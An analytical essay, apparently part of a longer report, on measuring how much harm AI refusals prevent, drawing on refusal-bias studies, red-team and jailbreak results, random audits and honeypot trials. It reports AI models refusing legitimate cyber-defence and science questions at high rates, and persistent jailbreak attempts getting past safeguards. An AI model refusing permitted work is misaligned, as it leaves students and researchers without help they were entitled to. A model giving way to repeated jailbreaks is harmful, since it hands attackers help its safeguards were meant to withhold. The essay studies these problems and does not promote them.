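The block rate does put an upper limit on π. The estimate is highest when f is zero, so π can't be more than b/s. In the example, a developer that knew nothing about f could conclude that at most 1.06% of its traffic is harmful. This limit is valid if s is right, but it is about a hundred times the true rate. It also doesn't limit the harmful share of the blocked requests, which could be anything up to 100%.

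### Tests in which nobody means harm

Sometimes testers know from who is asking that every sender is harmless, so any refusal turns away someone who meant no harm.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, from Scale AI, tested three models from 2024 and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

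Wording made a large difference to how often the models refused. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, and 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When the researchers removed the statements about permission, the refusal rate for those prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One explanation the researchers suggest is that attackers often claim to be authorised, so models have learned to distrust the claim.

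The exact percentages are less reliable than they look because the researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain that phrase and be counted as a refusal, which may have inflated the rates, particularly for malware analysis and system hardening. A summary on Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal", but the paper's total also includes partial refusals and vague answers.

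Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% to be refusals. The phrase search had flagged 50%, and the two methods agreed on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that the search wrongly flagged about 27% of the replies that weren't refusals. At that error rate, it would have flagged at least 27% of the full set, but it flagged only 12.2%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible true refusal rate of −22%. The 200 replies therefore can't be typical of the rest, so their error rates can't be used to correct the total. The true rate is probably below 12.2%, as the researchers acknowledge, but it isn't clear how far below.

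Science benchmarks are another source of harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell by nearly 38 points, moving it from second place to 94th. Its score on the Vals Index, a broader set of tasks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The filter was the same in both cases, but the Vals Index contains far fewer questions that trigger it.

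Other testers found rates in between. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of real sessions. The software around the model also affects the rate. LatchBio ran the later Fable 5.1 on one biology benchmark through two programs, and the model refused 49.3% of the time with one and 16.8% with the other. The formula therefore can't use a single false-positive rate, because the rate depends on the mix of subjects and on how people reach the model.

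Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A filter like that has both s and f close to 1, so a block is almost no evidence about the sender. Harmful requests then make up roughly the same share of blocked biology requests as of all biology requests. The Rogan-Gladen estimator fails here because its denominator, s − f, is close to zero.

### How a prompt reads and what its sender would do

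All these calculations require deciding which requests are harmful. In most tests, a human rater or an AI judge decides by comparing the request's text with a rulebook, so the label describes the text rather than what the sender would have done with an answer.

One of the competition prompts came from a student in a sanctioned contest, who asked for a tool to try default passwords across a network in order to train a team. Many raters would mark that request as harmful, and a strict rulebook might require them to. Better raters would still make such mistakes if the prompt left out the relevant facts.

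Raters also disagree with one another, mostly about the cases that matter here. *XSTest* deliberately uses clear-cut questions. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging prompts under different safety policies, says disputes over its labels should be few and mainly limited to a small set of "safe but sensitive" prompts, where a judge may react to a keyword. Such prompts are much more common in a log of refused biology requests, because the filter blocks many requests out of caution. High agreement on a benchmark is therefore little evidence that raters would agree on real refusals.

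How strictly to grade responses is partly a choice. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, many of the responses that graders marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use but also included procedural detail. Anthropic keeps its grading "deliberately conservative" so that it can see more kinds of failure. This makes sense for finding faults, but it overestimates harm.

AI judges can label millions of requests, but they have the same problem with rare events as other imperfect screening tests. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of benign requests as harmful would label about 1% of traffic harmful, even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Restricting the judge to refused requests, or having people examine a random sample of them, makes false alarms less of a problem, but the labels still describe only the text of a request, which doesn't show whether answering it would have caused harm.

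### Imagining everyone who might send the message

Models also have to guess at base rates when they decide whether to answer. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how its models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. The example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Some users might want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or asking for safety reasons, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if the message demands detailed instructions for making the gas.

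Anthropic reasons that Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices". It says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking mean harm, because those people could do little damage or the other users benefit a lot.

This is an informal cost-benefit calculation. Let m be the share of senders who would use the answer to do harm, h the extra harm each of them would do because of it, and g the benefit to each of the others. Answering is worthwhile if

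m × h < (1 − m) × g

If one sender in 1,000 would do harm, refusing makes sense only when the harm is more than 999 times the benefit to an ordinary user. If one in a million would, the harm has to be about a million times the benefit. A ratio that high is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but absurd for most other subjects.

I think the main strength of the exercise is that it directs attention to the right group of people. If a model checks only whether this user might be dangerous, the answer will nearly always be yes. Imagining the other 999 is a reminder that they exist and that refusing them has a downside. The exercise also handles unverifiable claims sensibly. A claim like "I'm a nurse" should make the model more likely to answer if honest senders write it more often than dishonest ones do.

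But the 1,000 users are imaginary. Claude can't look up who sends a message, and its impression comes from training, in which misuse may be much more or less common than in real traffic. A crowd of 1,000 is also too small for the most serious cases, since it would usually not include a one-in-a-million sender. And if Claude reliably answers one wording and refuses another, people who want to do harm will switch to the first, which raises m for the messages that seemed safe. The exercise is a reasonable way to make a decision without data, but its output is not evidence about the harm rate among refused requests.

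### Counts without denominators

The public record of AI harms is another possible source for a base rate. Several organisations collect incident reports, but a rate also needs a denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that regulators can calculate a rate for self-driving cars by dividing crashes by miles driven. For deepfakes and most other uses of AI, nobody knows the denominator. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may have reported a larger share of harms, or twice as many people may have used the systems.

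A developer can count its refusals exactly, but it doesn't know how many of the refused requests would have caused harm. Dividing the number of public incident reports by the number of refusals wouldn't give the base rate, since those incidents followed answered requests or involved other tools.

Developers have published a few figures from real traffic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate for a safeguard that silently altered some of Fable 5's replies about AI development, a policy the company later dropped. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the safeguard caught at least half of the requests it targeted, those requests made up at most 0.06% of traffic. This limit is tight because the safeguard rarely fired, and the same method gives a much looser limit for the biology filter, whose block rate was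 far higher.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers on real requests. It sampled traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had an AI model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, and measured how many of them the classifiers would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. This is a better way to estimate f than writing test prompts, because the requests came from real users. But users of the older models may have asked for different things than Fable 5.1's users do, and the rate at which a filter blocks defensive work doesn't measure how much of the traffic is defensive.

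### What average traffic hides

Red-team tests remain necessary because some attackers are too rare to show up in an ordinary sample of refused requests. If one refused request in ten million comes from someone capable of a major attack, a random sample of 10,000 refusals has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. By playing the attacker themselves, testers can estimate how much help such a person could get from the system. To estimate expected harm, a developer also needs to know how many such people there are.

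A determined person also keeps trying after the first refusal. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests that try to get around its safeguards (jailbreaks), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a refusal may recur or an attacker may learn from it, and OpenAI has other safeguards besides the model's refusals. But the calculation shows how a model can refuse most requests and still fail to stop many persistent attackers. OpenAI accordingly runs a separate test that the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

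Part of the gap in refusal rates between an old model and a new one can come from how the test prompts were chosen. OpenAI notes that the prompts in a similar set of jailbreak tests were designed to defeat its earlier models, so lower refusal rates are expected for those models.

The most informative red-team results show what the testers managed to produce. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The firm never obtained a complete working attack using Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it obtained one with help from a second, less capable model, but Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If that is right, refusing even these skilled and persistent users would have averted little harm on those tasks. The result can't be extended to biology,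 where the testers' tasks and the skills an attacker needs are different.

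## What would a random audit of refusals show?

A developer could audit a random sample of its refused requests in one of two ways. In a random review, experts read the requests, but nobody answers them. This can estimate how many refused requests look harmful to an expert. In a random release, the system answers the requests, and the developer watches for harm. Only a random release can estimate how often refused requests would cause harm if answered, and only if the developer can see what happens afterward.

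### Drawing the sample for a random review

The developer has to draw the sample before anyone looks at the requests. If reviewers choose what to read, they will pick alarming or puzzling cases, and their findings won't apply to the rest. User complaints are also a skewed sample, because people decide for themselves whether to complain. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports that it received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and granted 1,700, or about 3%. That doesn't mean 3% of all bans were mistaken, since someone with a harmless question may go elsewhere instead of appealing.

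The developer should also keep the sample out of the filter's training data. A filter trained on the reviewed requests would learn the experts' verdicts on those cases, so it would look more accurate on them than on new requests.

Finally, the sample should be stratified, which means dividing the refused requests into groups by filter score and topic and sampling each group separately. Suppose a filter refuses a million requests in a month, and experts read 1,000 from each of three score bands:

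| Filter score | Refused requests | Share of sample that looks harmful | Estimated number that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 700,000 | 1% | 7,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250,000 | 5% | 12,500 |
| Above 0.9 | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 39,500 (about 4%) |

The experts marked 460 of the 3,000 requests (15%) as harmful, but that figure is far too high because the sample overrepresents the top band. Weighting each band by its real size lowers it to 4%. An unstratified sample of 3,000 would include only about 150 requests from the top band, which would raise the standard error of that band's 40% harm rate from 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

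### What tax examiners miss

The US tax agency, the IRS, has long used random audits to estimate how common underpayment is. Its ordinary audits can't show this because they mostly target suspicious returns. The random sample is stratified by things like reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the programme began with about 45,000 returns for 2001. The annual sample shrank to between 12,500 and 14,200 for most of the following years and has recently been around 4,000, because the agency had fewer resources.

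IRS examiners miss a lot of underreporting. For 2014 to 2016, the audits implied that individuals underpaid their taxes by $145 billion a year through underreporting. When the IRS adjusted for what its examiners had missed, the estimate rose to $278 billion. To make the adjustment, the IRS compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income, and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found.

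IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the adjusted figure is too high or too low. The method estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would find, so it leaves out any scheme that every examiner misses. It can also overstate evasion, because if some examiners see evasion where there is none, it adjusts everyone else's results towards their mistakes. In a pilot study of returns with more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems from those the regular examiners found.

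Experts reading refused requests would have the same trouble, since random sampling doesn't help them recognise a dangerous project disguised as ordinary research. Unlike the IRS, which can't audit the same taxpayer twice to check its examiners, a developer can give the same request to five experts who don't see one another's verdicts. Their disagreements would show how unreliable a single reading is, though the same disguise might still fool all five.

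Outsiders may also doubt that a sample was random. In July 2022, a media outlet reported that the IRS might not have chosen taxpayers at random for its 2017 and 2019 samples. The IRS commissioner and members of Congress asked for a review, which the Treasury's tax inspectorate carried out (TIGTA, 2022). A developer could avoid such doubts by letting an outside body draw the sample.

The IRS now divides its sample in two. In 2021, it selected 1,500 returns by a method that gave every return some chance of being chosen, and another 2,500 because a model predicted that an audit would change the tax by a large amount. The 2,500 help catch evasion, but only the 1,500 can by themselves support an estimate for all taxpayers. A developer that wants both to catch attackers and to measure its refusals needs to divide its sample similarly.

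### Has any AI developer done this?

No AI developer seems to have published a random audit of its refusals, either by review or by release. Anthropic has a tool that could help with one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. The record of refusals is useful because a developer needs a list of them before it can sample them, and a refusal written by the model is otherwise ordinary text.

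On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They could therefore be another way to stratify the sample, but they couldn't replace the experts. Experts who read only the flagged conversations would not see the 22% that only the stronger classifier flags, or any harmful conversations that both systems miss.

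The closest thing to a large release happened by accident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a faulty setting disabled Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over the raw transcripts of everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62.

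The review left about one transcript unexplained for every two million exchanges. That rate is reassuring about the contractors, but it isn't an estimate of harm among refused requests. The exchanges included everything the contractors did, not just what the filter would have blocked, and people paid to rate a model may ask for different things than the public does. The review also didn't establish what anyone did with the answers.

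### How random release works

Suppose the system would normally refuse N requests. For each one, the developer sets a release probability e, such as 1 in 20, and lets a random number decide whether the system answers. If the developer can see which released requests led to harm, it can estimate harm if answered like this:

estimate = (1 / N) × sum of (Y / e) over the released requests

Y is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it didn't. A released request that had a 1 in 20 chance of release counts twenty times, like the rarely answered inputs in the counterfactual score. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is right on average because each request enters the sum with probability e and has weight 1/e when it does. This requires e to be above zero for every request, which is the positivity condition.

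The payment company Stripe has used this method on fraud. Michael Manapat, who worked on its fraud models, explained it in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Stripe's model scores each card payment and blocks those above some threshold, say 50 out of 100. Stripe then no longer learned which of the blocked payments were fraudulent. A year later it trained a new model on recent payments, and the results were much worse because the old model had removed the most obvious fraud from the data.

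Stripe's remedy was to let through a small share of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's made-up example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments, but Stripe lets through a random 5% of those 100,000. Of the 5,000 payments let through, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

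Releasing every blocked payment at the same rate is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and one that scores 51 might not be. Manapat recommends letting through many payments at 51, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. The weights then correct for the different rates. In one small example, Stripe releases two payments, one with a probability of 1 in 5 and the other of 1 in 4, and only the former is fraudulent. The fraud rate among blocked payments is then 5 out of 9, or 56%, rather than one out of two. (Here Manapat divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which makes little difference in a large sample.)

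### Learning from accepted cases only

Computer scientists have a model of Stripe's problem called apple tasting, because you can't tell whether an apple is good without tasting it. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, describe a learner that accepts or rejects each case in a series and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. If it rejects a good apple, it may therefore repeat the mistake forever. A filter that blocks every question about yeast, for instance, would never collect evidence that its rule was wrong.

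A learner therefore has to accept some doubtful cases in order to improve. The usual way is to do so at random. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, note that, apart from some trivial tasks, every earlier method relied on randomness. They built the first widely applicable method that doesn't, for settings where one of the candidate rules is always correct. The number of mistakes it makes over T cases grows at most in proportion to

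√(L × T × log T)

where L measures how complicated the set of candidate rules is. This grows more slowly than T, so the share of cases the learner gets wrong falls towards zero.

These results are less encouraging for dangerous requests, because the bound counts all mistakes equally, however harmful, and assumes the learner finds out that an apple is bad as soon as it tastes it. People can also adapt their requests. *Strategic Apple Tasting*, by Harris, Podimata and Wu, studies the problem when people change what they submit to get a better decision, as loan applicants might. A learner can do without randomness, but a developer that wants to measure harm if answered benefits from it, because the formula requires each request's chance of release.

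### Small release probabilities

The estimate becomes very noisy when e is small. Suppose that 100 out of a million refused requests would cause harm if answered, and the developer releases all of them with the same probability. The standard error of the estimated number of harms is √(100 × (1 − e) / e):

| Release probability | Harms caused by the releases, on average | Standard error of the estimate (true value: 100) |
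|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 316 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |

With a release probability of 1%, the developer would usually see zero, one or two harms, and would estimate the total at 0, 100 or 200. To get a much more precise estimate, it would have to release more requests and so cause more harm. It would have to cause about ten harms to bring the standard error down to about a third of the true value, however many refused requests there are.

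Unequal probabilities can make this worse. A payment with a release probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left it.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reduces the problem by pooling data from every decision rule used so far. The method then relies on the chance that at least one of the rules would have accepted the case, which is larger than the chance under the current rule alone. A developer could similarly pool data from several versions of its filter, but this doesn't help with requests that every version refuses.

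### How many harmless releases are enough?

Often the developer will observe no harm from the released cases. Manapat suggests measuring uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the released cases at random many times, with repeats, and seeing how much the estimate changes. If none of the cases caused harm, every redraw gives an estimate of zero, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the true rate is zero.

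A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be before seeing no harm would be surprising. If each release has a probability q of causing harm, the probability of no harm in n releases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This equals 5% when nq is about 3, so after n harmless releases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Rate to rule out | Harmless releases needed | Refused requests needed at a 1% release probability |
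|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 million |

In the first section's invented example, the rate of harm if answered was 1 in 100,000. Releasing 300,000 of those requests would lead to three successful attacks on average. Even if the true rate were half as high, the developer would have only a 22% chance of seeing no harm. For that chance to reach 90%, the true rate would have to be below about 1 in 2.8 million. An experiment of this size can therefore reassure the developer only when the requests are much safer than the limit it tests.

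The rule also applies within each group of a stratified sample. If the developer releases only five requests from the highest score band and none leads to harm, the rate in that band could still be as high as 45%. (For such small samples, 3/n is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

Reviewing a random sample of requests has the same statistical limit, although reading a request is much safer than answering it. If experts had read a random 3,000 of the contractor exchanges that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't flag and found nothing harmful, up to 1 in 1,000 could still have been harmful, or 133,000 out of 133 million.

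### Releasing people rather than requests

All these calculations assume that the releases are independent. Manapat points out that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe should allow or block a whole checkout session instead of deciding on each payment.

AI requests need the same treatment. If the system makes a new random draw each time, with a 1% chance of answering a blocked request, someone who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The most persistent users would be the most likely to succeed, and they could use the experiment to get around the filter.

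Large projects create the opposite error. An audit that releases a random 1% of refusals has practically no chance of releasing all 200 answers that the first section's project needs, so the developer would see no harm and might wrongly conclude that the filter was unnecessary.

Randomly assigning each user once, and keeping that assignment, solves both problems. But n must then be the number of users rather than requests, so 300,000 harmless releases to 10,000 people are weaker evidence than they appear. Any malicious user who is selected also gets every answer they ask for. Whether it is ethical for a developer to run such an experiment is a separate question.

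### Rejected borrowers in South Africa

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports on a random release run with a South African lender that suspected its staff of rejecting too many people. The lender offered small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. In late 2004, eight branches considered about 3,000 first-time applicants. Staff approved 1,405 in the ordinary way and had to sort the rest into two groups. The 705 in the "egregious" group, rejected for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit history, had no chance of a loan. The other 787 were classed as marginal.

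A computer then randomly assigned each marginal applicant to be approved or to stay rejected. The probability of being assigned to approval was 0.50 for people with better credit scores and 0.25 for those with worse ones. The applicants didn't know about the random step. The computer assigned 325 people to approval, but staff were cautious, partly because their pay depended on repayment, and gave loans to only 53% of them.

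Of the 172 marginal loans that resulted, borrowers repaid 71.5% in full, compared with 76.4% of the ordinary loans. The lender still made a profit of about $32 per marginal loan. Rejection also hurt applicants. Six to twelve months later, those the computer had picked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it hadn't, and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger at home, although they showed some signs of greater stress.

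The rejected applicants are a useful comparison group because they show what happens after a refusal. The people picked for approval took out 28% more loans in total than the others, so rejection reduced borrowing rather than just sending applicants to other lenders. To estimate harm averted, a developer would need the same comparison, with equally good information about the users it still refused. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* used a similar design with a lender in Manila.

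The South African study leaves out the 705 egregious applicants, who made up 47% of all rejections, so the lender learned nothing about how they would have repaid. The 71.5% doesn't cover all the marginal applicants either, since staff had turned down nearly half of those the computer approved, probably the riskier ones. Similarly, if an AI developer lets a request past its safety classifier, the model may still refuse it. The harm rate among answered requests would then be lower or higher than the rate for the whole group, depending on which requests the model refuses.

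### Which refusals could a developer release?

The lender and Stripe could learn from their releases because they saw the results, such as a missed payment or a disputed charge. Stripe waits about 60 days for disputes before it uses the data. Their losses were also limited and could be repaid. The median loan in South Africa was $127, and Manapat imagines a risk team setting aside $10,000 a month for fraud that it lets through on purpose. Tax audits release nothing, but the IRS can demand records that show what happened and can collect the unpaid tax.

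Few of the AI refusals that matter most have both features:

| Case | Does the developer or auditor see the outcome? | Is the loss limited and repayable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected loan | Yes, within months | Yes |
| Blocked card payment | Usually, within about two months | Yes |
| Tax return | Partly, since examiners miss a lot | Yes |
| Harmless coursework question | Partly, from the user's reaction | Usually there is none |
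| Sexualised picture of a real person | Yes, in the picture itself | No |
| Scam letter | Rarely | Sometimes, but a stranger loses the money |
| Advanced biology request | Almost never | No |

In the scam letter example, suppose the developer hears about only one in a hundred of the frauds its answers make possible. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would then need about 30 million releases with no known fraud instead of 300,000. If the true rate were at that limit, those releases would lead to around 300 frauds, and the developer would expect to hear about three of them.

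Random release is more practical for requests that a filter blocks only out of caution, such as those in Fable 5's safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that a request must look very clearly safe to stay out of this margin. The margin resembles the lender's marginal group. Anthropic could release a random share of it, keep blocking everything that looks clearly harmful, and use expert review for the rest. Since Opus 5 already answers blocked biology questions in Anthropic's apps, the experiment would measure the effect of getting Fable 5's answer instead of a weaker one. It could show how much better Fable 5's answers served students and scientists. It would still reveal little about rare attacks, because Anthropic would see what users typed next but not what they did in a laboratory.

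## What can be learned from what refused users do next?

After a refusal, a developer can often see what the user does next. The user may stop, explain a legitimate purpose, or reword the request and try again. Occasionally the developer learns that the user went to another service, or comes across the account in an investigation or a crime report. Each of these can serve as a proxy outcome, an observable event used in place of the harm. Proxies are easy to collect and don't require anyone to answer a dangerous request, but they are useful only if they are linked to harm in the right way.

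### When a proxy is valid

Let S equal 1 if the user does the observable thing, such as working on the same project the next day, and 0 if not. Like Y, it has two versions: S(1) if the system answers and S(0) if it refuses. S can stand in for harm under two conditions:

1. Users with S = 1 are more likely to cause harm than users with S = 0.
2. Among users with the same S, the harm rate is the same after an answer as after a refusal.

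Write a for the harm rate among users with S = 1, and b for the rate among the others. Under the second condition,

harm averted = (a − b) × E[S(1) − S(0) | refused]

Watching refused users reveals only S(0). To use the formula, a developer also needs a comparison group of users who got answers and an outside source for a and b.

The second condition fails easily. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 requests for help with a scam. If it had answered, 200 of the users would have been working on the scam in its chat the next day, and 20 of those would have defrauded someone. After the refusals, only 50 still work on it there, and 5 of them defraud someone. The proxy has fallen by 75%, and with a at 10% and b at zero, the formula implies that the refusals averted 15 frauds. But the other 150 users take the scam to a different chatbot, and 15 of them defraud someone, so there are 20 frauds either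 way and the refusals avert none. Criminologists call this displacement. In the company's records, these 150 users are indistinguishable from people who gave up.

### The next message

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Because models don't always refuse borderline requests, Kireyev could compare users who sent nearly identical prompts but got different treatment. This is somewhat like a small, unplanned random release.

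Kireyev measured whether users sent another message. The data allowed a precise estimate in 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

Simply comparing refused users with users who got answers overstates how many people leave because of a refusal, since people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. With the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got answers. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

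Kireyev also had an AI model classify the next message of 3,046 users who carried on after a refusal and 2,000 who carried on after an answer. Leaving out blank messages, the results were:

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates, for instance with threats or manipulation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
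| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Rewording is weak evidence of bad intent because people often do it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified messages in WildChat and found that about 31% of them were new attempts at an earlier request. Rewording also means something different after a refusal, when the user still has no answer, than after an answer, when the user may just want a change such as a shorter poem.

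Escalation looks more promising because it is three times as common after a refusal, but it may still identify few people who mean harm. Suppose that 1% of refused users mean harm, and that 60% of them escalate, compared with 15% of the rest. Then only about 4% of the users who escalate mean harm. Kireyev notes that both collections overrepresent enthusiasts and testers, many of whom may pressure a model just to see what it will do. The table also leaves out everyone who sent no further message, including anyone who took the request elsewhere.

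Whether a user explains a legitimate purpose is an unreliable sign of intent, because dishonest users can invent one and honest users may not bother to explain theirs. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support described refusals as insulting when the system misread what they wanted. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot took it for a request for medical advice. Participants wanted the system to ask what they meant before shutting the conversation down. If a refusal doesn't invite an explanation, the lack of one is poor evidence of the user's intent.

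Kireyev's method also needs requests that the model sometimes answers. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that the estimate for it was too imprecise to use. If a filter always blocks the same requests, positivity fails because there is no comparison group.

### Warnings on a decoy website

Researchers can use a decoy, or honeypot, to create a comparison group without giving anyone harmful material. The legal scholar Jeremy Prichard and others have run three randomised trials of this kind in Australia. They built a working fitness website and advertised it to young men on social media. The site carried fake advertisements for other sites, and anyone who clicked on one entered the experiment.

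*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes the first trial. The advertisement offered "barely legal" pornography, whose performers are adults but look younger, as a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. A computer assigned 419 people to five groups. The 100 in the control group went straight to the fake site's entrance page. The others first saw a warning about harm to viewers (74 people), harm to the performers (65), the ability of police to trace users (81) or possible illegality (99). Anyone who then clicked "enter" saw only a maintenance notice.

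The second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. One group saw a written warning about the law, another saw the same warning with an animation, and the control group saw no warning. The third, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), used the "barely legal" site again and compared a deterrent warning with messages that encouraged men to seek help.

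| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Second | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| Third | 474 | about 75% | 35–47% |

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention programmes, judges the warnings "effective" based on the first two trials. The size of the effect is less certain. In the first trial, the warning about illegality cut attempts to enter from 73% to 48%, but each group had about 100 people, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percentage points.

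Without a control group, the researchers would have overestimated the warning's effect. Of the men who saw that warning, 52% turned back, but so did 27% of those who saw no warning. This suggests that about half of the men who turned back after seeing the warning would have done so anyway. A developer that counts every user who stops after a refusal as a success overestimates the effect of refusals in the same way.

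The trials can't show how much harm the warnings prevented. Each one ended at the click, so nobody knows how many of the men who turned back found similar material on another site. It is also uncertain how well a click on an advertisement for legal pornography predicts a search for illegal material.

The men in the control group met no obstacle, much like users whose request the system answers, and 27% of them still went no further. A decoy can therefore give some idea of how many people would take the next step if nothing stopped them, which is part of the second factor in the first section's chain from request to harm. But far more people would abandon a weapons project, since it takes months and clicking a button takes a second.

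### Flagged searches on a real website

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) looked at what happened when a real website did something similar. In 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK whose search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed them to Stop It Now, a service for people worried about their own behaviour.

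Over the year to April 2023, 2,178,513 browsing sessions triggered at least one warning. Almost 82% triggered only one, and the evaluators call these the "desist" group. Another 5,637 sessions, about 0.3%, formed a "persist" group whose searches seemed unaffected by repeated warnings.

These figures probably make the warnings look more effective than they were. Each session is tied to a browser cookie rather than a person, and can last from a single visit to several months. If someone's browser deletes its cookies, each visit counts as a new session, so one persistent searcher can look like several people who each stopped after a single warning. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that they counted some people more than once and couldn't tell how many.

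Better evidence comes from comparing periods with the chatbot on and off. In July 2021, when only the warning was running, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share fell to 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running too, and rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month. The chatbot probably deterred some searches on Pornhub, although other things also changed over those two years. Scanlan and colleagues don't know whether the people it deterred went to other websites or the dark web. If they did, the second condition fails, because the same drop in searches would then mean a smaller drop in harm.

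The evaluators identified 46 people who contacted the Stop It Now helpline after seeing the warning or the chatbot, which the site had displayed about 2.8 million times. Contacting a helpline is much stronger evidence of a change in intentions than the absence of a search, but too few people did it to infer much about everyone else.

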